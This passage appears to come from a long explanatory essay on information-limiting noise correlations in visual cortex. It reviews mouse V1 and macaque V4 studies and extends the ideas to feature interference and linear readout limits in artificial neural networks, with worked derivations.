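In *High-precision coding in visual cortex*, Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021) recorded from up to 50,000 neurons at once in mouse V1 and higher visual areas. Their decoders had orientation discrimination thresholds of 0.35° for V1 and 0.37° for the higher areas. Both are more than ten times finer than the 4.8° limit from Rumyantsev and colleagues' data.

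Marius Pachitariu, one of the researchers, suspected that the other studies had recorded too few neurons, according to a news report from Janelia Research Campus, where the group worked. Le and Wei later found some support for this. When they decoded orientation in the standard way from random subsets of Stringer and colleagues' neurons, with about as many neurons as the earlier studies had recorded, the apparent limit was around 4°. A ceiling of about 5° therefore cannot be a general property of mouse V1, although the stimuli and decoding methods also differed between the studies.

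### Plateaus without a ceiling on information

Some measures level off because they have a maximum value. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, estimated how much information 8,991 neurons in mouse V1 carried about which of 32 gratings an animal was seeing. The estimate came within 1 per cent of 5 bits with 613 neurons and then stopped rising. This plateau was not caused by limiting noise, because 5 bits is the maximum for 32 equally likely gratings and the calculation assumed that the neurons' noise was independent. The percentage of correct answers also levels off as it approaches its maximum of 100, which is why Kafashan and colleagues used a form of Fisher information instead.

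Fisher information has no such maximum, but a saturating curve can fit it well even if the information never stops growing. Suppose a population of N neurons has information √N, so it is 10 for 100 neurons and 20 for 400. The saturating curve that passes through those two points has a ceiling of 30. Between them, the curve is off by at most about 6 per cent, which noisy data could easily hide. At 40,000 neurons, however, the curve gives just under 30, while the true value is 200.

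Moosavi and colleagues generalize the objection. If I₀, the information without differential correlations, can be any increasing function of N, then for any finite recording and any sufficiently small ε, some choice of I₀ makes the formula I = I₀/(1 + εI₀) fit exactly. The fit is therefore evidence for a ceiling only if we know how I₀ grows. Kafashan and colleagues assumed that I₀ grows steadily, which fitted their data better than the alternatives they tried. But their unbounded model also assumed that information grows in proportion to N, so rejecting it does not rule out slow, unlimited growth.

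Their straight lines are also limited evidence about large populations. On a plot against 1/N, a single neuron is at 1, and all populations of more than 100 neurons fall between 0 and 0.01. A line can therefore fit nearly all of the plot closely and still be wrong about large populations.

### Extrapolating from the pattern of the noise

Moosavi and colleagues studied how the noise and the signal are spread across directions in activity space, rather than fitting a curve to the total information. They used recordings from five of Stringer and colleagues' mice, with 17,631 to 21,469 neurons per mouse. The mice had seen gratings oriented between 43° and 47°, with about 1,000 trials per degree. Moosavi and colleagues divided the trials at 45° and measured how well the neurons' activity distinguished the two groups.

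The method builds on the breakdown of information into separate noise directions, in which a direction with noise variance λᵢ, at an angle θᵢ to the signal, contributes |f′|² cos²θᵢ/λᵢ. Moosavi and colleagues ranked the directions from noisiest to quietest and found two regularities:

- The variance falls with rank as a power law, λᵢ ∝ N·i^−(1+α), for directions near the top of the ranking. Each of these leading variances grows in proportion to N.
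- Noisier directions hold more of the signal, also according to a power law: cos²θᵢ is proportional to λᵢ^γ. A larger γ means that the signal is more concentrated in the noisiest directions.

Since |f′|² also grows in proportion to N, signal and noise grow at the same rate in each leading direction. The i-th direction therefore contributes a fixed amount of information, proportional to i^−(γ−1)(1+α), and adding neurons increases the total only by adding directions further down the ranking. Information levels off if and only if the sum of these contributions is finite, which requires (γ − 1)(1 + α) > 1, so γ must exceed a critical value of (2 + α)/(1 + α).

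In one mouse, α was 0.164, so the critical value was 1.859. The estimated γ was well below that, at 1.415, so each direction's contribution falls roughly as one over the square root of its rank, too slowly for the sum to converge. If the first direction contributes 1 unit of information, the first five contribute 3.3, the first hundred about 20 and the first ten thousand about 225. The total grows as N^0.517. Halving the typical error would take about 15 times as many neurons, versus four times as many if their noise were independent.

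The result was the same in the other four mice. After a correction for the limited number of trials, γ averaged 1.26 across the five mice, against a critical value of 1.91, and was below the critical value in each mouse.

These numbers also show how a false plateau can arise. A decoder confined to the first five directions would never obtain more than 3.3 units, no matter how many neurons it used, because the growth comes from the other directions. Rumyantsev and colleagues instead chose the five directions that best separated the stimuli. But when Moosavi and colleagues applied that method to simulated neurons whose information had no limit, the estimated information still levelled off.

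Rumyantsev and colleagues had checked for this kind of problem. In their data, keeping more than five directions made decoding worse, and a different method gave the same plateau. But a decoder cannot learn good weights for hundreds of weak directions from only a few hundred trials, so its performance may drop even if those directions contain information. Their checks therefore cannot show whether the information was missing or there were too few trials to decode it.

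Moosavi and colleagues also extrapolated to reach their conclusion. The recordings contained about 20,000 neurons, but they estimated γ for the first mouse by averaging values from subsets of 1,000 to 2,500. The conclusion holds only if both power laws continue far beyond the measured range, and a weak differential component might become noticeable only in larger populations. In their simulations, the method correctly distinguished populations with and without a ceiling, but they warn that large values of γ are hard to estimate from limited data.

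Their analysis also leaves out the limits set by the finite number of neurons in V1 and the finite information that reaches V1 from the eye. "Without bound" therefore describes the pattern of noise in the recordings and does not mean that a real mouse could acquire unlimited information about a grating.

### Comparing two halves of a population

Le and Wei's method does not require a curve that levels off. They divide the recorded neurons at random into two halves, train a separate decoder on each and compare the errors of the two decoders on the same trials. If a shared fluctuation δ makes all the neurons respond as though the stimulus had shifted, the errors are

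X₁ = δ + φ₁ and X₂ = δ + φ₂,

where φ₁ and φ₂ come from noise private to each half. If the private errors are unrelated to each other and to δ, the covariance of X₁ and X₂ is the variance of δ. This is the ε of differential correlations, and 1/ε is the ceiling.

The advantage is clearest in small populations. In the earlier example, where δ has a standard deviation of 1°, the results would be:

| Neurons | Typical error using all neurons | Correlation between the halves' errors | Size of δ estimated from the covariance |
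| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.41° | 0.33 | 1° |
| 1,000 | 1.05° | 0.83 | 1° |
| 10,000 | 1.005° | 0.98 | 1° |

With 100 neurons, the full decoder's error overstates δ by 41 per cent, whereas the covariance is correct on average. In simulations, Le and Wei found that the two halves' errors were almost unrelated when the noise was independent, and also when all the neurons became more or less responsive together, a shared fluctuation that does not limit information. When they added a random 5° shift to the stimulus, the method recovered that shift.

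They first applied the method to head-direction cells in mice, which together encode the direction the animal's head is facing. With 100 to 200 cells per session, decoding was still improving as they added cells and had not reached a plateau. From the covariance, they nevertheless estimated limiting noise with a standard deviation of about 8.15°, which varied little across 42 sessions. This is plausible because leading models represent head direction as the position of a bump of activity on a ring, and noise that moves the bump looks exactly like a turn of the head.

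For V1, they used two sets of recordings from Stringer and colleagues. In the first, the gratings covered the whole circle of orientations. Direct decoding with all the neurons had an error of about 2°, and the split method estimated limiting noise of 0.82°. The second set used gratings between 43° and 47°, the same stimulus set that Moosavi and colleagues used. They estimated limiting noise of 0.26° for this set, whereas Moosavi and colleagues found no limit. The 0.26° estimate implies a ceiling on information ten times as high as the 0.82° estimate does.

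The journal *eLife*, which publishes reviews alongside papers, called the study valuable but judged the evidence for the method's robustness incomplete. One reviewer questioned the assumption that the private errors are unrelated. Other kinds of shared noise can affect both halves, and their influence disappears only as the halves become large. If there are many such kinds, the halves might need to contain a very large number of neurons.

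The same reviewer pointed out that both decoders learn from the same trials. If the animal happened to be more alert during the training trials with one stimulus than with another, both decoders would adjust to this coincidence and later make similar errors, which the method would count as limiting noise. Training the decoders on separate sets of trials would avoid the problem.

Another reviewer focused on the number of trials. Le and Wei discarded most of the trials in the 43–47° set to match the whole-circle set, which had roughly 12 per degree, and their estimate rose from 0.26° to about 0.6°. The neurons and their noise were the same, so a shortage of trials can more than double the estimate. The figure of 0.82° may therefore be too high. Too few trials are less likely to have inflated the 0.26° figure, because the estimate stopped falling once there were about 150 trials per degree.

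The derivation also assumes that the decoders are unbiased, which is a further risk with the narrow stimulus set. (This point comes from the derivation, not the reviews.) Decoders trained on limited data often pull their estimates toward the middle of the range. If both decoders moved every estimate a fifth of the way toward 45°, they would share an error on each trial, with a standard deviation of 0.23° across the set, nearly as large as the whole estimate of 0.26°. Calculating the covariance separately for each orientation would remove this effect.

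### Whether the two results conflict

Even if the split method works perfectly, a positive covariance in a finite recording does not prove that there is a ceiling. The following argument is not in either paper. Let V be the error variance of the best linear readout of each half, and C the covariance of their errors. Averaging the two estimates gives a readout of the whole population with variance (V + C)/2. This cannot be smaller than 1/I_N, the variance of the best linear readout of all N neurons, so

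C ≥ 2/I_N − V.

With independent noise, half the neurons carry half the information, so V is 2/I_N and the covariance C can be zero. If information grows more slowly than N, V is smaller and C has to be positive. For Moosavi and colleagues' growth rate of N^0.517, doubling the number of neurons multiplies the information by 1.43, so V is 1.43/I_N and C is at least 0.57/I_N. The covariance between the halves would then be more than half of the full population's error variance, even though the population's information never levels off.

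The two hypotheses differ in how the covariance changes as neurons are added. It settles at a fixed value if information has a ceiling; otherwise it keeps falling toward zero, because it can never exceed V. At the growth rate N^0.517, ten times as many neurons would reduce the estimated size of the limiting noise by a factor of about 1.8.

In the whole-circle recordings, Le and Wei's estimate fell from about 1° with a tenth of the neurons to 0.82° with all of them. Under the power law, it would have fallen to about 0.55°. This favours a ceiling, but these recordings have only 12 trials per degree, and errors caused by too few training trials could also keep the estimate from falling. In the 43–47° recordings, which have far more trials, the estimate was still drifting down beyond 5,000 neurons. Le and Wei attribute the drift to the difficulty of measuring such a small quantity, but slow,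 unlimited growth in information would also produce it, so the data do not yet show whether information levels off.

Both sides accept that noise correlations in V1 make a large population carry less information than independent neurons would. Both also put any ceiling on that information far above the 2020 and 2021 estimates. At either of Le and Wei's values, limiting noise in V1 would be much too small to explain how poorly mice discriminate orientations and directions of motion. The behavioural thresholds that Kafashan and colleagues collected range from 6.6° to about 40°, depending on the experiment. If information-limiting noise does set those thresholds, most of it must enter after V1 or be absent when mice watch the gratings passively, as they did in these V1 recordings.

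## Where does the noise come from, in a brain and in a deterministic network?

Much of the randomness in a brain arises within single neurons, because synapses release their chemical signals partly at random, and averaging across a large population removes it. Limiting noise has to move all the neurons together along f′. Noise that arose separately in each neuron would be unlikely to do this, but it is expected of noise that enters the signal before it spreads across the population.

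### Noise that arrives with the signal

V1 has far more neurons than the retina has output cells, and Kohn and colleagues give this expansion as one source of differential correlations. Their reason is the data-processing inequality, a theorem that no operation on a signal can increase the information it carries. V1's neurons together therefore can't carry more information about an image than the retina sends, however many of them there are.

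Suppose 100 input neurons each carry 0.01 per square degree of information, or 1 in total, and feed 10,000 cortical neurons of the same quality. If the cortical neurons had independent noise, they would carry 100 per square degree, a hundred times more than they received. Their noise must therefore be correlated. If it consists of independent noise plus a differential component, then by the formula for the ceiling, ε must be at least 0.99 square degrees.

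Let the matrix W hold the strengths of the connections from the input neurons to the cortical neurons. A small stimulus change of size δ changes the input activity by δf′ and the cortical activity by δWf′. Input noise passes through the same connections, so a fluctuation of δf′ in the input also changes the cortical activity by δWf′. No choice of W can separate this noise from the stimulus change, because both change the input activity in the same way.

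In some network models, inhibitory neurons track the excitatory ones so closely that they cancel most shared fluctuations. Kohn and colleagues point out that this can't remove every correlation when the input carries limited information, since the network would then contain more information than it received. In one well-known model the correlations vanish as the network grows, but its input comes from N independent neurons, so the input information grows too.

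Kanitscheider, Coen Cagli and Pouget (2015), in *Origin of information-limiting noise correlations*, showed that limited input alone can produce information-limiting correlations. Their model of V1 had no fluctuations in cortical state and extracted orientation from a noisy image as well as possible. It still produced noise correlations like those in recordings, and its information saturated at a level consistent with behaviour. But limited input can't be the main reason that mice discriminate clear gratings poorly, because their V1 carries far more information than they use.

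Some of the noise may already be correlated in a way that makes stimuli harder to distinguish before it leaves the eye. *Information Geometry of the Retinal Representation Manifold* (2023) found that the noisiest pattern in modelled retinal responses was closely aligned with the pattern that best distinguished stimuli. Removing the noise correlations made the responses easier to discriminate at every population size tested. The paper calls these correlations information-limiting, although a loss at every tested size does not show that information would level off in larger populations. The effect can also depend on the stimulus, as it did in Mahuas and colleagues' study of the rat retina.

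Animals' choices provide a less direct argument. Even when the stimulus stays the same, a single neuron's fluctuations can slightly predict the animal's decision. According to *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* (Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues, 2018), if the brain reads its neurons optimally, the correlation between one neuron's response and the animal's estimate equals the animal's threshold divided by the neuron's threshold.

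In the earlier population of 10,000 neurons, each neuron has a typical error of 10°. If the noise were independent, the population's error would be 0.1° and the correlation would be only 0.01. With limiting noise of 1°, the correlation would be about 0.1. Experimenters find measurable correlations, which fits limited information. The correlations could also arise if information keeps growing with the population but the brain wastes almost all of it by reading only the noisiest patterns of activity.

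### Errors in the computation

Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) argue in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* that such waste is common, and that in complex tasks it matters more than noise inside the brain. They give the example of a politician who hires two polling companies, one that asks 900 people each week and one that asks 100. The best estimate of the politician's approval gives the larger poll nine times the weight of the smaller one, but a politician who doesn't know the sample sizes might give the two polls equal weight.

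If true approval is always 60 per cent, the typical error is 1.5 percentage points for the best estimate and 2.6 for the simple average. The simple average is a fixed rule that adds no randomness, but its error is larger because it gives too much weight to the less reliable number.

Beck and colleagues built a model network that combines sight and sound to locate an object. With the right connections, the randomness of individual output neurons averaged out, and a large network came close to the best possible accuracy. When the connections gave too much weight to the less reliable sense, adding more output neurons did not remove the extra error, because all of them received the same badly weighted mixture and shared its error.

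A brain could learn the right weights for combining two polls. To do the same for recognising an object in a natural scene, it would need an exact account of how shape, lighting, position and everything else combine to produce an image, and Beck and colleagues argue that no brain could compute with one. Their view has some experimental support. The Drugowitsch Lab (2016) reports a study by Wyart and colleagues that identified inference itself, rather than sensory noise or random choice of action, as the main source of variability in people's behaviour.

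An approximate computation makes variable errors only if its inputs vary, because a wrong rule gives the same wrong answer each time it receives the same numbers. In the polling example, the variation comes from whom the companies happen to ask. In vision, it can also come from nuisance variables such as lighting, which Beck and colleagues count as external noise. An approximate computation that fails to discount the lighting makes errors that vary from image to image, even in a deterministic system.

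### Expectations fed back to sensory neurons

Higher areas of the brain also send signals back to sensory ones. On a traditional view, this feedback and learning both make sensory neurons less redundant, partly by suppressing harmful shared noise. A rival view, generative inference, holds that sensory neurons represent beliefs about the world that combine new evidence with expectations from higher areas. If an edge's orientation in one part of an image predicts its orientation elsewhere, feedback can carry to each neuron what the others have detected. The neurons then share more information and more errors, so on this view learning should make them more redundant.

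Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) tested these opposite predictions in *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*. They recorded from V4, an area further along the visual pathway than V1, while two monkeys trained for weeks to distinguish horizontal from vertical in one task and the two diagonals in another. Each trial showed 1.6 seconds of flickering visual noise in which one orientation was slightly stronger, and the monkey reported that orientation with an eye movement.

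For each session, the researchers calculated the linear Fisher information in a fixed number of neurons, first with the trials intact and then with them shuffled. They defined redundancy as the shuffled information minus the real information. Redundancy was near zero at the start of training and increased in all four combinations of monkey and task. By the end, about half of each neuron's information was redundant with that of the other recorded neurons. The table gives rank correlations across sessions between redundancy and an index of how well the monkey had learned the task.

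| Monkey and task | Recording units analysed | Redundancy and learning | Real information and learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R, horizontal/vertical | 17 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| R, diagonals | 18 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| G, diagonals | 44 | 0.61 | −0.15 (not significant) |
| G, horizontal/vertical | 55 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

Redundancy and information in the recorded neurons usually increased together. Shuffled information, which adds up what each neuron carries separately, increased faster than real information. A simulation of 256 neurons showed how feedback could produce this pattern by sharing information among neurons. Each neuron gained some information from the others, so a small sample became more informative, while the information in the whole population fell slightly. The average noise correlation showed no consistent change in the monkeys, and would have been a poor guide to these changes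 in redundancy and information.

The timing suggests that feedback or connections within V4 cause the effect, rather than a permanent change in the wiring that leads to V4. In three of the four cases, redundancy increased over the course of a trial once the monkey had learned the task. In the fourth, it increased within the first 450 milliseconds. When the monkeys only had to watch similar images, redundancy in the same neurons did not consistently increase with learning. These images were shown for less time, 0.4 seconds, but that can't explain the difference on its own, because redundancy was similar in the two conditions early in training.

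These are small samples from two animals, and other kinds of correlation can make neurons redundant without setting a ceiling. If the redundancy did come entirely from differential correlations, the formula for the ceiling would imply that a sample whose information is halved by correlations already carries half of what the whole population could. A few dozen neurons would then be halfway to the ceiling, a conclusion the paper does not draw. Kafashan and colleagues' estimates for passive mice put a sample of 329 neurons only about a quarter of the way there.

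### Why limited information can survive later noise

A signal passes through several more stages before it affects behaviour, and each adds noise. In *Robust information propagation through noisy neural circuits*, Zylberberg, Pouget and colleagues (2016) found that, counterintuitively, a population that already has harmful correlations can lose the least information to this added noise.

Two simulated populations of 100 neurons had the same tuning curves, nearly the same variances and the same information about an angle. One had differential correlations, meaning that its shared fluctuation pointed along f′, while the other's pointed in a slightly different direction. With independent noise added at the next stage, the population with differential correlations kept much more of its information.

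A simpler case shows why. Suppose f′ has length 1, and population A has a noise variance of 1 along it. Population B has a noise variance of 100 along a direction 10° away from f′, and only 0.03 at right angles to that direction. Both populations carry about 1 unit of information, but almost all of B's comes from the low-variance direction. Adding independent noise with a variance of 0.1 to every neuron increases A's variance along f′ from 1 to 1.1, so A keeps 91 per cent of its information. B's variance in the low-variance direction increases from 0.03 to 0.13, so B keeps only 24 per cent.

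The comparison depends on the two populations starting with equal information. Adding differential noise to a population never increases the information that reaches the next stage. But once information is limited, later noise may reduce it only slightly more. In the earlier example with 10,000 neurons and limiting noise of 1°, later noise that halved I₀ from 100 to 50 would reduce the information only from 0.99 to 0.98 per square degree.

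### A network that repeats itself exactly

A trained artificial network usually has no synaptic noise or changes in alertness, so its noise covariance Σ for a fixed input is zero, and f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′ has no finite value. Any difference between two activity patterns, however small, would distinguish their inputs perfectly. To compare networks with brains, we need another source of variation.

One source of noise is ambiguity in the input. A blurred photograph may not show clearly where an object is, and the sentence "They met at the bank" doesn't specify whether "bank" means a riverbank. Many different inputs are compatible with the same value of the variable, and the network's activity differs among them.

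Weimar, Rachbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Fisher Information Flow in Artificial Neural Networks*, measured the effect of such ambiguity. They etched a small "space invader" figure into an opaque slide, lit it so dimly that camera noise swamped the image, and photographed it many times at each of several horizontal positions. They trained a network to estimate the figure's position from a photograph. The network was deterministic, so all the variation in its activity for a given position came from the photographs.

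Because of the data-processing limit, Fisher information about the position can't increase from one layer to the next in a network of this kind, even where the network expands. This one expanded from 432 input values to a first layer of 1,000 units. Before training, the network lost much of the information at steps that could not be reversed. After training, about 80 per cent reached the output. In a second network, which the researchers trained on simulated data with Gaussian noise, almost all of the information reached the output.

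The missing 20 per cent seems to come from approximation, much as Beck and colleagues described. The loss shrank when Weimar and colleagues trained the network on a narrower range of positions and disappeared when they used only the three central ones.

The limit applies to full Fisher information. Linear Fisher information can increase between layers, because a layer may convert information into a form that a linear readout can use, but it can never exceed the full information in the input. So a layer's information about an ambiguous variable is finite, however many neurons the layer has. In both the network and the brain, noise arrives with the signal, and adding neurons can't remove it.

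### Variation in the other features

The other source of variation remains even when every input is clear, because texts that all mention a dog still differ in what else they contain.

*Population Coding with Motion Energy Filters* (Klam, Zemel and Pouget, 2008) is a close precedent. It simulated the responses of 125 noiseless motion detectors, modelled on V1 neurons, to moving gratings with random pixel noise, to random dots and to photographs of natural scenes. With the photographs, all the variation in their responses to a given direction of motion came from the scene's content. Klam and colleagues called this variation noise because it carried no information about direction, but they noted that it did carry information about features such as luminance and texture.

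This "noise" produced correlations much like those in recorded neurons. The average correlation was 0.12 for random dots, the same as Zohary and colleagues found in monkeys, and 0.38 for natural scenes. The correlations accounted for 40 to 90 per cent of the information about direction, depending on the type of image, so they did not make the detectors redundant. Because the detectors shared responses to irrelevant content, a readout could cancel much of its effect, so variation in other features is not necessarily harmful when neurons share it.

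The same approach gives a definition for superposed features, though Klam and colleagues do not go this far. In the sum r = a₁w₁ + … + a_M w_M, hold a_i fixed and let every other feature vary across inputs, with variance σ_j² for feature j. That feature moves the activity back and forth along w_j, which contributes a covariance of σ_j² w_j w_jᵀ. If the features are independent, these contributions add up to the interference covariance

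K_i = Σ_{j≠i} σ_j² w_j w_jᵀ,

which takes the place of the noise covariance, with w_i as the signal direction.

Each term has the same form as a differential correlation, ε f′f′ᵀ, but along a different feature's direction. Variation in feature j looks exactly like a change in feature i only if their directions coincide. The sum of these terms can still have variance along w_i even if none of them points that way. For example, with three directions at 120° in a plane and variances of 1, K₁ has a variance of ½ along w₁ and 1½ at right angles to it.

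If the features are not independent, both the signal direction and the covariance change. For example, if "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together, then as the "December" feature increases, the mean activity moves along the "December" direction, w_i, plus part of the "Christmas" direction. The signal direction measured from ordinary inputs is therefore no longer w_i. Correlations among the remaining features also add cross terms, such as w_j w_kᵀ, to the covariance.

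### Can variation be noise if someone could subtract it?

One objection to treating K_i as a noise covariance is that the interference isn't random. Someone who knew the values of all the other features could multiply each by its direction, subtract the results from the activity and be left with exactly a_i w_i. On this view, interference is a signal about the other features, and it is noise only to someone who reads the activity without knowing their values.

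The description is correct, but it also fits much of what neuroscientists call noise. In the thought experiment with a secretly rotated edge, an observer who learned the angle of rotation could correct for it. Similarly, an eye movement shifts the image on the retina, and researchers who ignore eye position will count the resulting change in activity as noise. Liu and colleagues checked that their result held after controlling for eye movements.

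Other fluctuations reflect the animal's internal state. Bondy, Haefner and Cumming (2018), in *Feedback determines the structure of correlated variability in primary visual cortex*, compared noise correlations in V1 across tasks. They found no part of the correlations that stayed fixed, although they had expected one. The changes were consistent with a single modulating input. An experimenter might be unable to predict such an input, but Kohn and colleagues suggest that circuits elsewhere in the brain with access to it could cancel its effect entirely.

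A readout can correct for interference only if it can obtain the values it needs to subtract, and a readout confined to one layer has to estimate them from the same activity it is trying to correct. The three directions in the plane satisfy w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0, so adding the same amount to all three features leaves the activity unchanged. For example, the feature values (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) collide, meaning that they produce the same activity. No readout of that layer can distinguish them unless something else rules one of them out. Given a₂ = 1 and a₃ = 0 from another source, a readout could recover a₁.

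In some networks, skip connections also carry activity from an earlier layer past the next one, so a later layer may receive information about the other features that the middle layer has mixed together. A readout with access to this information can remove some of the interference. If the readout can use only the middle layer, the interference has the same effect on a linear estimate as random noise with covariance K_i.

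Input ambiguity remains even when an observer has full access. If a photograph leaves an object's exact position ambiguous, someone who sees every pixel and every unit in the network still can't recover it. Widening a layer can't supply the missing information either, although it can reduce interference by making room for feature directions to be further apart.

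## When does overlap between features cap what a linear readout recovers?

A linear readout can cancel the interference from one other feature by discarding all activity along that feature's direction, but this also discards whatever part of the wanted feature lies along the same direction. The size of the loss depends on the angle between the two features' directions, and it has been calculated for neurons that respond to several objects at once.

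### Two objects in one population

When an animal sees two objects together, many neurons in its visual cortex respond with roughly a weighted average of their responses to each object alone. In *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, Orhan and Ma (2014) call this stimulus mixing and calculate its effect on how precisely a readout can estimate each object.

With two stimuli, s₁ and s₂, the population has two signal directions, one for a small change in each stimulus. Let θ be the angle between them, and suppose every neuron has independent noise of the same variance. Orhan and Ma's formula for the variance of the best unbiased estimate of s₁, when s₂ is also unknown, then reduces to

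Var(ŝ₁) = 1 / (I₁(1 − cos²θ)),

where I₁ is the information about s₁ if s₂ were known. Two directions at right angles cost nothing. An angle of 60° leaves 75 per cent of the information, and an angle of about 26°, whose cosine is 0.9, leaves 19 per cent.

The errors in the two estimates have a correlation of −cos θ. At 26° that is −0.9, so a readout that overestimates one stimulus will usually underestimate the other. The readout can still estimate one combination of the two stimuli precisely, but it estimates how much each contributed poorly.

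Suppose half the neurons respond only to the first object and half only to the second. Now suppose instead that the first half gives 60 per cent of its weight to the first object and 40 per cent to the second, and the other half does the reverse. If both objects produce the same pattern of slopes within each half, the cosine between the two objects' slopes is 0.92. The slopes for each object are also smaller overall, and only 7.7 per cent of the information about the first object remains. Halving every neuron's response without mixing, and with the same noise, would leave 25 per cent.

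Orhan and Ma also found in their more realistic models that mixing usually harmed decoding more than even a large drop in response strength or a large increase in noise. They suggest that attention helps mainly by making neurons respond to one object at a time, and less by making them respond more strongly. The harm from mixing grew with the number of objects. It shrank somewhat if different neurons mixed the objects in different proportions, which moves the two signal directions apart.

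However, mixing alone does not cap the information. The angle θ stays about the same as an experimenter samples more neurons from a population, and so does the factor 1 − cos²θ. If the noise is independent, the information therefore still grows in proportion to N. In Orhan and Ma's model, the information levelled off only when neurons with identically shaped tuning curves also had correlated noise.

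The formula describes unbiased estimates, but overlap can also cause bias. In *Unconscious biases in neural populations coding multiple stimuli*, Keemink, Tailor and van Rossum (2018) studied this problem in populations that would encode a single stimulus without bias.

### One interfering feature

Orhan and Ma's formula assumes that the readout uses no prior information about the second stimulus. But a feature in a network usually has a limited range of values, which a readout can use. The following calculation is not from their paper.

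Two features have directions w₁ and w₂ in a layer of N neurons. Each direction has length √N, so each neuron contributes 1 to its squared length on average. Feature 2 has variance 1. Each neuron also has private noise with variance 1, which in an artificial network could represent rounding errors or activity that no feature explains.

Split w₁ into a part at right angles to w₂ and a part along it:

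- The part at right angles has a squared length of N(1 − cos²θ). The only noise there is private, with a variance of 1.
- The part along w₂ has a squared length of N cos²θ. The variance there is N + 1, because feature 2 contributes N and the private noise contributes 1.

The fluctuations in the two parts are independent, so their information adds up:

I₁ = N(1 − cos²θ) + N cos²θ/(N + 1).

The first term is Orhan and Ma's result. The second term, which never exceeds 1, is the gain from taking into account how much feature 2 varies.

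| Neurons | cos θ = 0 | cos θ = 0.9 | cos θ = 0.99 | cos θ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 2.6 | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 100 | 19.8 | 2.96 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 191 | 20.9 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,901 | 200 | 0.9999 |

If the directions coincide, the first term disappears and the information is N/(N + 1). This is the formula for differential correlations, I₀/(1 + εI₀), with I₀ = N and ε = 1. If the cosine is 0.9, a thousand neurons carry 191 units of information instead of about 1, even though feature 2 varies just as much. In large populations, this overlap reduces the information to about a fifth of what it would be without overlap, but the information still grows with the number of neurons.

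A cosine of 0.99 would be hard to tell from a cosine of 1 in a recording of ten neurons. The difference is clear only when N(1 − cos²θ) is well above 1, which takes well over 50 neurons when the cosine is 0.99.

The other way to get a ceiling is for the two directions to become more closely aligned as neurons are added. Moosavi and colleagues derive a general condition for how fast this has to happen, which in this example requires 1 − cos²θ to shrink at least as fast as 1/N. Suppose every neuron responds to both features with equal strength, and the two responses have opposite signs in ten neurons and the same sign in all the rest. Only those ten neurons distinguish the features, so the information approaches 41 as more of the others are added. Random sampling would not usually produce this pattern, because the proportion of neurons that respond differently to the two features settles at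 a fixed value.

### Many interfering features

It would be strange for a network to learn two features with identical directions, but when there are many features, a combination of the others can point in exactly the same direction as feature i even if no single one does.

To see this, remove the private noise, so that all the variation comes from other features, and assume that the features are independent. If no combination of the other directions adds up to w_i, a linear readout can cancel all the interference and the information about feature i is unlimited. With more features than neurons, there are usually many combinations that do add up to it:

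Σ_{j≠i} c_j w_j = w_i.

Increasing each of the other features by its c_j then changes the activity exactly as increasing a_i by 1 would. The linear Fisher information about feature i turns out to be

I_i = min Σ_{j≠i} c_j²/σ_j²,

where σ_j² is the variance of feature j and the minimum is over all the combinations that add up to w_i. (This derivation is not from the papers either, though it uses only standard linear algebra.) Each term is the square of the change in one feature, measured in that feature's standard deviations. The information is therefore low if modest, ordinary changes in other features can produce the same activity as a change in feature i.

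To prove it, take any readout v that is unbiased for small changes, so vᵀw_i = 1. Because the combination adds up to w_i, the readout has to respond to it just as strongly, so Σ c_j(vᵀw_j) = 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits how large a sum of products can be, then gives

1 ≤ (Σ c_j²/σ_j²) · (Σ σ_j²(vᵀw_j)²).

The second factor is the variance of the interference in the readout, so this variance is at least 1 divided by the first factor. This limit holds for every combination that adds up to w_i, and the combination with the smallest first factor gives the strictest limit. The best readout, with weights proportional to K_i⁻¹w_i, reaches that strictest limit.

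For two values of feature i that differ by 1, d′ is √I_i, which is the total size, in standard deviations, of the smallest joint change in other features that produces the same activity. If that change is half a standard deviation, d′ is 0.5.

In the example of three directions at 120° in a plane, the only way to write w₁ as a combination of the other two is w₁ = −w₂ − w₃. If features 2 and 3 each have variance 1, the information about feature 1 is 1 + 1 = 2. If each had variance 0.1, it would be 10 + 10 = 20.

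When a single feature j has the same direction and length as feature i, setting c_j = 1 reproduces feature i. The information then cannot exceed 1/σ_j², which is the usual 1/ε ceiling for differential correlations, with ε = σ_j².

Overlap can cap what a linear readout recovers even when each pair of features overlaps only slightly. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and 101 features, each feature with a variance of 1. The first 100 features each drive their own neuron, and the last raises every neuron by 0.1, so its overlap with each of the others is only 0.1. But raising each of the others by 0.1 produces exactly the same activity, and the squares of those changes, divided by the variances, sum to only 100 × 0.1² = 1. The information about the last feature is therefore 1, the same as if one other feature pointed in exactly its direction. With 10,000 neurons and 10,001 features in the same arrangement,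 the overlaps would fall to 0.01, but the information would still be 1.

The first 100 features are hardly affected. Matching feature 1 requires raising the last feature by 10 and lowering the other 99 by 1 each, so the information about feature 1 is 100 + 99 = 199. A linear readout can therefore recover some features almost perfectly and others poorly from the same layer.

### Features spread evenly over the layer

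Now suppose the M directions all have length 1, all the features have the same variance σ², and the directions are spread so evenly that the total variance is the same in every direction of activity space. The features contribute a total variance of Mσ² over N dimensions, or Mσ²/N per dimension. Along w_i, feature i itself accounts for σ² of this, so the interference there has a variance of σ²(M − N)/N. Activity at right angles to w_i fluctuates independently of it and is no help in cancelling the interference. The information is therefore

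I_i = N/(σ²(M − N)).

For three features in a plane with variances of 1, this gives 2 again.

An unbiased estimate has an error variance of 1/I_i, which can be worse than no estimate at all. With eight times as many features as neurons, it is 7σ², whereas always guessing the feature's mean has an error of only σ². A readout does better if it also shrinks its estimates toward the mean. The fraction of the feature's variance that the best such readout recovers is

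σ²I_i/(1 + σ²I_i) = N/M.

With eight features per neuron, this is one eighth. The shrunken estimate has an error of ⅞σ², only slightly better than guessing the mean.

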